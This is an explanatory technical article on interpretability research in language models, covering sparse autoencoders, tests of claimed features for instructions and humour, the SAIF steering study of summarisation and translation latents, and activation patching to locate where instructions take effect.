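# Features inside language models that respond to instructions and to humour

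## Features inside a language model and how they are tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, converting each piece into long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, try to work out what these numbers stand for. They have found patterns, called features, that appear whenever a text mentions a particular bridge or prime minister. They also claim to have found features for less tangible things, such as a request to summarise a document, or a joke. These claims are much harder to check, because one can search a text for a bridge's name but has no comparable way to find jokes.

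### Tokens, layers and neurons

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers (26 in this model), and its state at any one layer is the token's activation there. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has two parts. An attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token by itself. Both parts add their output to the activation and leave the rest of it standing. Researchers therefore speak of a residual stream that runs through the model, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update at each layer,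 which in simplified notation is

h_new = h_old + Attention(h_old) + MLP(h_mid)

where h_mid is the activation after attention has made its addition. Because everything adds up, an experimenter can stop at any layer, read the activation, change it, and let the model carry on from there.

The feed-forward network computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. A neuron is one entry of the list σ(W₁h + b₁). In the simplest case, σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron is zero on some tokens and positive on others, where it is said to "fire".

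A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red and blue take one axis each, and purple is at (1, 1), so that point could mean either purple or red and blue together. This ambiguity causes little trouble if most features are absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the standard treatment of the idea, describes small networks that had to fit five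 features into two dimensions while the experimenters varied how rarely each feature occurred.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

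Single neurons are unreliable units of analysis, and most work now looks for directions in the model's activations. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one recognisable property of the text. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to that property, so that turning the feature up or down changes what the model does. Much of the disagreement over particular features is about whether anyone has shown this causal relevance.

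### Sparse autoencoders

How does one find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for? The commonest tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation z as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, use for the basic version, with light changes, it has two steps:

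a(z) = σ(zW_enc + b_enc)

SAE(z) = a(z)W_dec + b_dec

The encoder turns z into a much longer list a(z), most of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, and each latent owns one row of W_dec, which is its direction. The decoder multiplies every direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make the following loss small:

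L(z) = ‖z − SAE(z)‖² + λ‖a(z)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latent strengths, with λ setting how heavily they are penalized. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct activations accurately without disentangling anything. The SAE could also reduce the second term just by making the strengths tiny and the directions correspondingly long, so designers must prevent this, usually by fixing the length of each direction at one.

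A dictionary of three latents in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Let the directions be (1, 0) for requests, (0, 1) for humour and (−0.6, −0.8) for computer code. Let the encoder use the same three directions, set all offsets to zero, and take ReLU as σ. Suppose that the last token of "Tell me a joke" has the activation z = (2, 1). Multiplying z with each direction gives

- requests: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
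- humour: 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
- code: 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × (−0.8) = −2

ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so a(z) = (2, 1, 0). The decoder returns 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = (2, 1), which is the original activation. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

Suppose a request for code has the request feature at strength 2 and the code feature at strength 1. The activation is 2(1, 0) + 1(−0.6, −0.8) = (1.4, −0.8), and the encoder produces 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2, so a(z) = (1.4, 0, 0). The code latent is zero even though the activation includes code. A search over possible latent values would find the correct answer, (2, 0, 1), but an encoder makes a single pass and does not search. Training can reduce such misses, but it seems unlikely to eliminate them in a dictionary with tens of thousands of overlapping directions.

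In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Versions of SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, while those for Meta's Llama 3.1 use TopK, which keeps only the k strongest latents on each token. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for the activations of several layers, and researchers also train crosscoders jointly on two models to compare the models. In every version, people or other language models label the latents after training, based on the texts on which they fire, and the labels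 are sometimes wrong.

Good average scores for an SAE's dictionary are not evidence that a particular latent is real, so each latent needs tests of its own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. On activations from real models, SAEs with parts held at or near their random starting values scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These results do not prove that a given joke latent is spurious.

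### Finding a feature from labelled texts

Researchers can use an SAE without deciding in advance what to look for. If they already have a feature in mind, they can use simpler methods, which all start from two sets of texts, such as jokes and other passages.

The simplest way to find a candidate joke direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation over the jokes minus the average over the other texts. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). It includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not that difference has to do with humour. If the jokes come from a web forum and the other texts from a newspaper, the direction partly reflects the difference between forum and newspaper writing.

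A linear probe is a classifier with weights w and an offset b, trained to output the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)) that the activation z comes from a joke. It usually separates the two sets better than a difference of means, because training picks whatever weights separate them best. But those weights may rely on information the model doesn't use, so a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activation.

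The third approach returns to individual neurons and counts how often each one fires. Researchers record the share of joke tokens and the share of other tokens on which each neuron fires, and keep the neurons with the largest gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, did something close to this with SAE latents in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. To find latents for refusal, they wrote an exchange in which a user asks how to hack a computer and the assistant apologises and declines, then ranked latents by how often and how strongly they fired on the assistant's words. The procedure takes little compute, but a latent for apologies or for hacking could rank just as high. Their measure of success cannot show which kind of latent they found, because it counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such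 as "I'm sorry".

Any search of this kind also covers so many latents that some may match the chosen texts by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents, each firing on a random half of all texts. The chance that a given latent fires on all of five jokes and none of five other texts is 1 in 1,024, so about 64 meaningless latents would look perfect. Real latents fire much less often, so this figure is only an illustration, but chance matches are why a claim about a latent should rest on texts that were not used to select it.

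### Four questions for any claimed feature

However someone found a feature, the same four questions apply to it.

1. Does it fire whenever the property is present (sensitivity)? A joke feature ought to fire on "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest."
2. Does it stay silent otherwise (specificity)? It ought to be at zero on "I used to be a banker, but I lost my job."
3. Does removing it damage the behaviour (necessity)? Without it, the model should complete "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with the pun less often than before.
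4. Does adding it produce the behaviour (sufficiency)? With it added, a question about train times should get an answer with a pun in it.

Bricken and colleagues carried out all four tests on a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The latent did not fire on all Arabic script. For instance, it missed the prefix "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Finally, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the latent at its highest observed value, and found that the continuations changed as expected for an Arabic-script feature. Few features since have been examined as thoroughly, and this one was easier to test because a computer can recognise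 Arabic letters.

Sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires on the texts it should, is the property that studies most often neglect. Researchers usually inspect a feature by reading the texts on which it fires, which does not show them the texts it missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, so flaws in the new texts do not explain most of the misses. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some texts. A latent for words that start with S may not fire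 on "short" if that word has its own latent, and a joke latent could miss puns if a separate latent represents them.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, make the measure precise for paraphrases. The sensitivity of latent i is

S_i = E over x with A_i(x) = 1 of P(A_i(x′) = 1)

where A_i(x) = 1 means that the latent fires on text x, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average for rare latents fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k, the number of latents allowed per token, rose from 32 to 128. Rare latents tend to sit just above the cut-off, and a small change of wording lets a competitor push them below it. For instruction features this is a fair test, since "summarise this" and "give me the gist" ask for the same thing. For jokes it is a doubtful one. Most puns do not survive a paraphrase, and a humour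 feature that goes silent when the joke is gone has done exactly what it should.

How specific a feature appears depends heavily on the text used to test it. Suppose that a feature fires on 90% of joke tokens and 1% of all others. In a test set that is half jokes, 99% of its firings are correct. In ordinary text, if one token in a thousand belongs to a joke, only about 8% of its firings are correct, because there are so many more non-joke tokens on which it can fire by mistake. Balanced test sets therefore make features for rare properties look more specific than they are in ordinary text. The most precise test uses a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the property under study, like the two sentences about the banker. A large random sample of text gives the most realistic test. The two methods can give different results, and a careful study would report both.

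Removing a feature, known as ablation, means subtracting its contribution from the activation, so z becomes z − a_i d_i, where a_i is the strength of the latent and d_i its direction. If ablation has no effect, that is only weak evidence against the feature, since other latents may carry the same information. If the model stops telling jokes, the cause may be damage so general that it can no longer write a sentence. The experimenter therefore has to show that other abilities survive, and preferably that removing a random latent of similar strength does less harm.

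Steering means adding a feature, which changes z to z + αd_i, where α sets the strength. Templeton and colleagues raised a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that adding the direction produces relevant output, but weaker evidence about normal operation, where the latent never reaches such values. Steering results also depend on how the output is judged. In the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), a language model rates from 0 to 2 how well a text incorporates a concept, without regard to logical coherence, so a paragraph about comedians might well count as humorous. *AxBench* found that simple baselines steer better than SAEs do, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied that SAEs can perform better. Neither result directly shows whether a given latent represents a given concept.

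### Concepts that are not people, places or things

The best-known features stand for entities. Besides the bridge, Templeton and colleagues list latents for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher and Abraham Lincoln. Non-entity concepts are not particular people, places or things. They may be tasks such as summarising, tones such as sarcasm, or speech acts such as asking a rhetorical question.

Researchers test latents for entities mainly with words associated with those entities. To find out whether their dictionaries had a latent for Feynman, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman" and looked at the five strongest latents on the last token. They checked sensitivity by giving the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the strongest every time. To study how common a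 concept must be before it gets a latent, they counted the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in the training data, though even here "lead" caused false matches. Humour is harder to test this way because no word reliably marks it. The word "joke" appears in plenty of sentences that are not funny and hardly ever in jokes themselves. A latent that fires on "joke" may represent only the word, and a latent that fires on real jokes may respond to the layout of the joke websites in the training data or to the clipped style of punchlines.

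When no particular word marks a property, a person or a model has to judge whether a text has it. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the texts on which a latent fired matched its description. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of texts that have the property, and they note that this problem gets worse as features become more abstract.

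A latent can be tested even when no fixed word marks its concept, though this takes labour and ingenuity. The same researchers found a latent that fires on a misspelt variable name in a Python program, and they tested it by varying one thing at a time. It fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When they turned it up on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have had without the bug. Humour is harder to test this way because people disagree about what is funny, whereas a bug is a matter of fact.

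The remaining difficulty is that humour can depend on a long stretch of text, while an SAE works on one token at a time. The activation at a token reflects only the text up to that point. The sentence about the banker contains no joke until "interest", and in a longer text the humour may depend on a remark several paragraphs back. It is therefore unclear on which token a joke feature should fire. Experimenters may use the activation at the last token, the average over the passage or the highest value, and the same feature can pass a test under one measure and fail under another. Standard procedures can also exclude features that depend on long context before testing. Tian and colleagues cut their examples down to ten tokens on either side of the one that fired, and dropped every latent that did not still fire on at least 90% of the shortened texts. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler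 features. A latent that needs the whole set-up of a story before it fires on the punchline would probably never have entered their sample.

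## Summarisation and translation features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Users can ask for a summary in many ways, so a summarisation feature should respond to the request itself and not to any one word in it. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their five tasks were summarising, translating into French, English or Chinese, and including a given keyword, such as "Sunday", in the answer. They concluded that a model represents an instruction through a set of latents, about 15 in their experiments, and that adding these latents can make the model follow an instruction that isn't in the prompt. This steering works to a degree, but it is much less clear that the latents represent the instructions.

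### How SAIF selects latents

He and colleagues prepared 800 pairs of inputs for each instruction. Each pair consisted of a text from XNLI, a collection of sentences in 15 languages, and the same text with the instruction added. They worded every instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. For summarisation, the English versions included "Summarize this sentence" and "Give me the bullet points of the given content". They needed several wordings because a direction found with only one hardly worked once they rephrased the instruction.

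They then gave each latent a score:

C_j = (1/N) Σ_i 1(in pair i, latent j is on with the instruction and off without it)

N is the number of pairs, "on" means above zero, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Five invented pairs illustrate the score. Each cell gives a latent's strength without the instruction, then with it.

| Pair | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
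| 1 | 0 → 3 | 5 → 9 | 0 → 1 |
| 2 | 0 → 2 | 5 → 8 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 9 | 0 → 2 |
| 4 | 0 → 4 | 4 → 9 | 1 → 0 |
| 5 | 0 → 1 | 5 → 9 | 0 → 3 |
| C_j | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0/5 = 0 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Latent B scores zero because it was already on without the instruction, even though the instruction nearly doubles its strength. Latent C switches off in two pairs but still scores 0.6, because switching off does not lower the score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes SAIF as choosing the latents with the largest differences in activation frequency, which is slightly inaccurate. By that measure, latent C would score only 0.2, because it fires on three inputs with the instruction and two without.

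The 15 latents with the highest scores form the set for an instruction. A latent is unlikely to be among them by chance. A latent that fires at random on a fraction p of inputs would score about p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and the sampling error with 800 pairs is only about 0.015. A bigger concern is that the two inputs in a pair differ in more than the task. Only one contains a request of any kind, and only one reliably contains words like "sentence" or "text".

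### Adding the latents to the model

To steer a model, He and colleagues give it a text without an instruction and change the activation at the last token:

z_new = z + Σ_i α_i v_i, with α_i = μ_i + βs_i

In this rule, v_i is the direction of latent i, μ_i is its average strength on inputs that include the instruction, s_i is the standard deviation of its strength on those inputs, and β is a number the experimenter chooses. If a latent has strengths of 10, 12 and 14 on three such inputs, then μ is 12 and s is 2. α is then 12 when β is 0, the default, and 14 when β is 1. The latent reaches these strengths in normal use, so the test is more realistic than the Golden Gate Bridge experiment.

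Steering worked on the Gemma models for β between −1 and 1, but on Llama only between −0.1 and 0.1. He and colleagues suggest that Llama has stricter boundaries between its features and tolerates noise less well. But they also found that the strengths of Llama's latents vary more relative to their averages, which alone would narrow the range that works. Setting β to 1 raises the strength by 10% if s is a tenth of μ, but setting β to 0.1 has the same effect if s is as large as μ.

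### Results for translation into French

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the steered outputs. It received the text, the instruction and the output, and chose A if the output completely followed the instruction, B if it contained keywords from the instruction without completely following it, and C if it was irrelevant. It voted five times on each output, and a split vote went to the lower grade. Strict accuracy is the share of outputs with an A, and loose accuracy is the share with an A or a B. Repeated votes smooth out random variation, but they don't correct a mistake the grader makes every time.

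He et al. give the most detail for French. Adding only the top-ranked latent gave zero accuracy, and so did adding latent 15425 in layer 25, which fires on mentions of languages and translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five latents, began to rise at about ten and peaked at 15, where strict accuracy was about 0.25 and loose accuracy about 0.7. It then fell steadily as the number of latents increased to 30. They infer from this that no single latent captures an instruction and that too many latents add noise.

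Accuracy might instead rise and fall because adding more latents makes the total change larger, so that one latent changes the activation too little and 30 change it too much. If every direction has length 1, all are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 10, then one latent changes the activation by 10, 15 latents change it by 10 × √15, or about 39, and 30 latents change it by about 55. A fair test would compare one latent at a strength of 39 with 15 latents at a strength of 10 each.

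Other results suggest that a single latent is sometimes enough. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) includes tests on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a request for output in JSON format. Steering with single latents at a weight of 200 reached accuracies of 91% and 92%. This counts against a general rule that instructions need many latents, but it does not refute the SAIF result for French, because producing a format is easier than translating a sentence.

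In the standard set-up, strict accuracy was 0.23 and loose accuracy was 0.64, so 41% of all outputs contained keywords from the instruction but did not carry it out. He and colleagues describe such outputs as showing that the model understands the instruction, but the grader's criteria require only keywords. One such output responds to a sentence about a divorce with "French Translation:" and then a request to translate the translation into French. The grader can also be generous in awarding an A, as in their example of a strict success. The Chinese sentence describes a soup as less clear than Robi's and also inedible, while the French output describes a simple soup whose taste "hesitates" and omits that nobody could eat it.

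Accuracy was also higher when the instruction followed the text than when it came first (0.23 against 0.14 on the strict measure, 0.64 against 0.47 on the loose one). With the instruction last, the latents fired more strongly and more consistently, most of them on over 80% of inputs. The scores listed for the original model, presumably with the instruction written out, were also higher in this order (0.75 against 0.56). So part of the effect may arise because these models follow instructions better when the instructions come last, whether or not SAEs are involved.

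The instruction's position also determines which token comes last. If He and colleagues selected latents at the last token, where they also steer, then putting the instruction at the end means that one input in each pair ends on the text and the other on the instruction. Latents for the instruction's closing words can then score highly. When the instruction comes first, both inputs end on the same word of the same text, so any difference there must come from information the model carried forward from earlier tokens. Putting the instruction first is therefore a better test of whether the latents represent a task, even though it gave worse steering scores.

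He and colleagues also found that the top 20 latents vary together more closely when the instruction comes last, which they take as a sign that the latents cooperate. But latents that all respond to the same closing words would show the same correlation.

### Results for summarisation

There is much less evidence on summarisation than on translation. He and colleagues report that steering reached strict accuracy of over 30% across their tasks, with loose accuracy slightly below that of a written instruction. The 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.23 and 0.25 they give for French, so it should probably be treated as approximate for summarisation too. They tested the number of latents and the choice of layer only on French translation, and all the individual latents they describe come from that task. Their results don't show whether summarisation also needs 15 latents, or what its latents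 respond to.

Strict accuracy is also a weaker measure for summarisation than for translation. A reader can easily see whether an output is in French, but the texts to be summarised are single sentences, and a summary of one sentence is hard to tell from a paraphrase. He and colleagues describe the ideal summary as a clear topic sentence followed by supporting details, but such a summary would often be longer than the original sentence.

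The example of a strict success is a Chinese sentence about government help for retired people who want to return to work. The steered model produced an English sentence that omits the opening clause, about how few workers support each retiree, and translates most of the rest quite closely. This output would have answered "translate this into English" nearly as well. In a loose success, the input is a rambling remark about using a computer at night and at weekends, and the output is "Let me break down this sentence and give you a summary", with no summary after it. In a failed case, the model only commented on the economic reforms that the text described.

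The successful example shows some change in behaviour, since a model with no instruction would be unlikely to restate a Chinese sentence in shorter English. A test of whether the model is summarising should use longer texts, limit the length of the output, and check that it keeps the main point. The same grader should also assess outputs from models steered with 15 random latents at matching strengths.

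### A request, a word or an output

He and colleagues looked up the French latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the texts on which each latent fires most strongly. For latent 15425, these include a book translated from Russian, instructions for changing the language settings of a games console, and a remark by someone who fears that their English is worse than another person's French. Nobody in these texts asks for a translation. The latent seems to represent the subject of languages and translation, so it would fail the test of specificity as a feature for the instruction to translate.

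Some of the other latents may have been selected because they respond to the vocabulary of the instructions. Two of the English wordings were "Translate the sentence to French" and "Convert this sentence to French". One selected latent has an example text that contains such a request, which supports SAIF. But the example for another is about what "both sentences" discuss, a third concerns a man who ends his sentences in a certain way, and a fourth asks how to convert text into hyperlinks. One example per latent is weak evidence, but latents for the word "sentence" would easily pass the selection test, and "Summarize this sentence" should activate them just as well.

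Comparisons with and without an instruction can also reveal latents for rules in general. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* found that the latents that became prominent only when an instruction was present included one for rules and conditions in user agreements and another for legal terminology. Steering with the user-agreement latent gave 82% accuracy, better than the written instruction, so a latent can be useful for steering towards an instruction without being specific to it.

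The strongest objection to the French results is that SAIF takes its latents from the last layer, where steering can directly raise the scores of French tokens. Loose accuracy drops from 0.64 at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B to 0.33 at layer 24, and latents from earlier layers produced repetitive, irrelevant text. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation z and turns it into a score for every possible next token. Ignoring the rescaling, the score of token t is u_t · z, where u_t is that token's list of weights. Adding αd to z changes the score by α(u_t · d). If u_t · d is 0.1 for the token "French" and α is 40, its score rises by 4, and its odds relative to a token with an unchanged score rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

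At that point there are no layers left in which the added direction could trigger translation, but it can make the model write certain words. The second-ranked latent promotes "French", "France" and "Paris", and the thirteenth-ranked promotes ordinary French words such as "bienfaits" and "attentes". Once the model has written "French translation:", it reads those words along with the text, and they work as a written instruction. This would explain both the successes and the failures, including one output that consists of the word "Translation" repeated dozens of times. It would also mean that the latents encode the beginning of an answer rather than the request.

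Later work on translation in Gemma 2 2B gives this reading some support. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that fire on most translation prompts and push the activation in a consistent direction. They left the written instruction in place and changed the strength of latents that were already active. Zeroing the selected latents in layer 25 raised the rate of failed English-to-Chinese translations by 48 percentage points. This shows that the model needs these latents to produce the translation, but not whether they represent the instruction or Chinese output.

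Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, repeated this search with different source, target and prompt languages. They measured quality with COMET, an automatic score that compares a translation with its source and a reference translation. One latent in layer 25 had opposite effects depending on the target language. Setting it to zero lowered COMET by 8.7 to 12.1 points for translation into Chinese or Japanese, but raised it by 3.0 points for translation into English. Doubling it lowered COMET by 19.7 points for translation into English. Setting the second layer-25 latent in their set to zero produced the same reversal. Nguyen and colleagues count both latents as inconsistent, but a latent that promotes non-English output would behave this way. Only one of the four settings had English as its target, so the pattern needs checking with more languages.

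Latents in the middle of the network look more like representations of a task. Wu and colleagues doubled one latent in layer 12, and failed translations from English into Chinese fell from 19% to 10%. Doubling it also reduced failures in Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although they had found it using only Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues found 22 latents that recurred in all four of their settings, but only one, in layer 10, consistently improved translation when doubled and harmed it when removed, across 23 combinations of languages. Methods like SAIF, which select latents by how regularly they fire, may therefore select many that don't consistently affect the task.

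These single-latent results are compatible with SAIF's finding that one latent achieves nothing, because SAIF tests whether latents can replace a missing instruction, while the later studies strengthen the model's response to an instruction it has already read. There is also some doubt about the exact latents, because neither of the two that Wu and colleagues single out is among the 42 that Nguyen and colleagues found with the same method for English-to-Chinese translation. The two groups may have used dictionaries that number their latents differently, or the original result may not have replicated.

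### Comparing one instruction with another

A better experiment would compare different instructions on the same text. The table below gives the expected pattern for four kinds of latent when only the sentence after the text changes.

| What the latent represents | "Summarise this sentence." | "Translate this sentence into French." | "Give me the gist." | "This sentence is a summary." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
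| Any request | on | on | on | off |
| The word "sentence" | on | on | off | on |
| "Summarise" and related words | on | off | off | on |
| A request to summarise | on | off | on | off |

SAIF compares each of the first three columns with a text that has nothing after it, so all four kinds of latent could score highly. Comparing the first column with the second removes general request latents and latents for "sentence", and the last two columns separate the task from the word. Asking for a summary and a translation in both French and English would separate the task from the output language. A translation latent would activate on both translation requests, while a latent for French output would activate on both requests for French.

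None of the later studies discussed here makes this comparison in full, but several control part of it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) studies function vectors, using uninformative instructions rather than no instruction as its baseline. A function vector is an average of attention module outputs, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform a task. Vectors built from real instructions still improved performance on prompts without any instruction, so they must encode more than the presence of a request.

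Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, compared summarisation directly with other tasks, using 200 instructions for each of six types. They listed the neurons that fired most often for each instruction, then measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number that appeared in either list. Two lists of 100 neurons with 60 in common would score 60/140, or 0.43. The lists for summarisation instructions overlapped strongly with one another, as one would expect if some neurons were specific to the task.

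These neurons also overlapped strongly with those for classification instructions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overlap to skills the two tasks share. But half of the instructions for each task were written by humans and came from the same collection, FLAN, so the neurons may partly reflect how FLAN phrases its instructions. The comparison included no translation instructions and did not use the same text for different tasks.

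For simpler tasks, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ideal design in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they converted the output of each attention head, a separate unit of an attention module, into the words it most strongly promotes. On "The capital city of Japan is", some heads promote words like "cities", which name the task rather than its answer. The researchers recorded the average output of such heads and inserted it, at increased strength, while the model processed only "Japan:". The model then named capitals more often. Outputs recorded from questions about a country's currency did not have this effect.

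This comparison changes the task but keeps the subject the same, so neither a general signal for questions nor a feature for Japan can explain the result. On average, 73% of the heads were shared between prompts that stated the task in words and prompts that illustrated it with examples such as "Korea: Seoul". The example prompts never mention the word "capital" or "city", so the heads are not just copying a word from the prompt. But Yang and colleagues studied short answers, such as a capital or an antonym, and summarising may work differently.

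Nguyen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a latent's effects on translation and summarisation. They doubled their layer-10 latent in Gemma 2 2B while the model summarised 100 texts in each of four languages. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in order, changed by no more than 0.014. This suggests that the latent helps with translation but not summarisation, though a decline would have been hard to detect because the scores were already close to zero before the change (0.007 for Arabic, 0.024 for Chinese, 0.038 for Russian and 0.131 for Vietnamese). The metric may also work poorly on non-Latin scripts, since only Vietnamese is written in Latin script.

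The researchers used different texts for summarisation and translation, and they did not remove the latent during summarisation or report whether it fires on a request to summarise. One of their translation examples is more informative because the text and the instruction stay the same. Gemma 2 2B was asked to translate an English news passage about strikes in Germany into Chinese. It did so when the latent was doubled, but when the latent was set to zero it wrote one English sentence about what the passage describes, which is close to a summary. In their other example, the model still produced a translation with the latent removed. Across all the English-to-Chinese tests, removing the latent raised the share of outputs that were not translations from 36% to 53%.

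## Where in the network an instruction takes effect

SAIF steered best in the last layer, whereas the translation latents that look most like representations of a task lie near the middle of the network. Depth matters because a feature can change how a model carries out an instruction only if there are later layers to carry it out. Three studies use activation patching to locate instructions without a dictionary of latents, so their results don't depend on the quality of an SAE.

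### Activation patching

Patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, illustrate it with a prompt that lists "fruit: mango, metal: iron", followed by a request for the value of "fruit". In a second prompt, the request is for the value of "metal". The experimenter runs the second prompt and saves the activation of "metal" at, say, layer 5. They run the first prompt up to layer 5, replace the activation of "fruit" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model answers "iron", the later layers still take the choice of field from that token. If it answers "mango", they no longer rely on that token, because earlier layers have already passed the information to other tokens.

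*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives the general rule that the model computes its activations in the usual order, but uses the supplied value at each patched location and continues from there. Unlike steering, patching requires no choice of strength, since the model itself produced the activation. But no real prompt would produce the mixture of activations in a patched run, and the later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. As with ablation, a patch with no effect is only weak evidence, because other tokens may carry a copy of the information.

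### The onset layer in Llama models

Pola and Balasubramanian built pairs of prompts that differ only in a keyword. Each prompt contains everything needed for the answer, so that the model doesn't have to recall any facts.

| Task | Content of the prompt | Keywords | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value | glyph: sigma, fruit: orange | glyph / fruit | sigma / orange |
| Quote attribution | Jack suggests the park, Ben the river | park / river | jack / ben |
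| Letter selection | the word "moonlight" | first / last | m / t |
| Two-hop (key-value, then letter) | color: indigo, animal: camel; give the first letter of the selected value | color / animal | i / c |

They patched the keyword at each layer ℓ in turn and recorded the flip rate:

FlipRate_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_n 1(in pair n, the patched run gives the other prompt's answer)

In all three models tested (the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B), the flip rate is high from the earliest layers, then falls to nearly zero. The point where it falls is more informative than the high rate at the start, which is expected because swapping the activation there is almost the same as swapping the word.

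To locate the fall, they split the curve in two at every possible point, replace each part with its average, and choose the split with the smallest squared error. Suppose the flip rates at layers 1 to 8 are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. A split after layer 4 gives averages of 0.95 and 0.05 and a total squared error of 0.04. A split after layer 3 gives an error of 0.61, and a split after layer 5 gives 0.46. The onset layer is the last one before the break, which here is layer 4. The procedure finds a break in every curve, even one that declines steadily, so an onset layer means little unless the curve has a steep drop.

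Pola and Balasubramanian mark the onset as a line on each graph and don't list layer numbers. The three models have 16, 28 and 32 layers. The onset differs between models and tasks, but the flip rate is consistently high before it and low after it.

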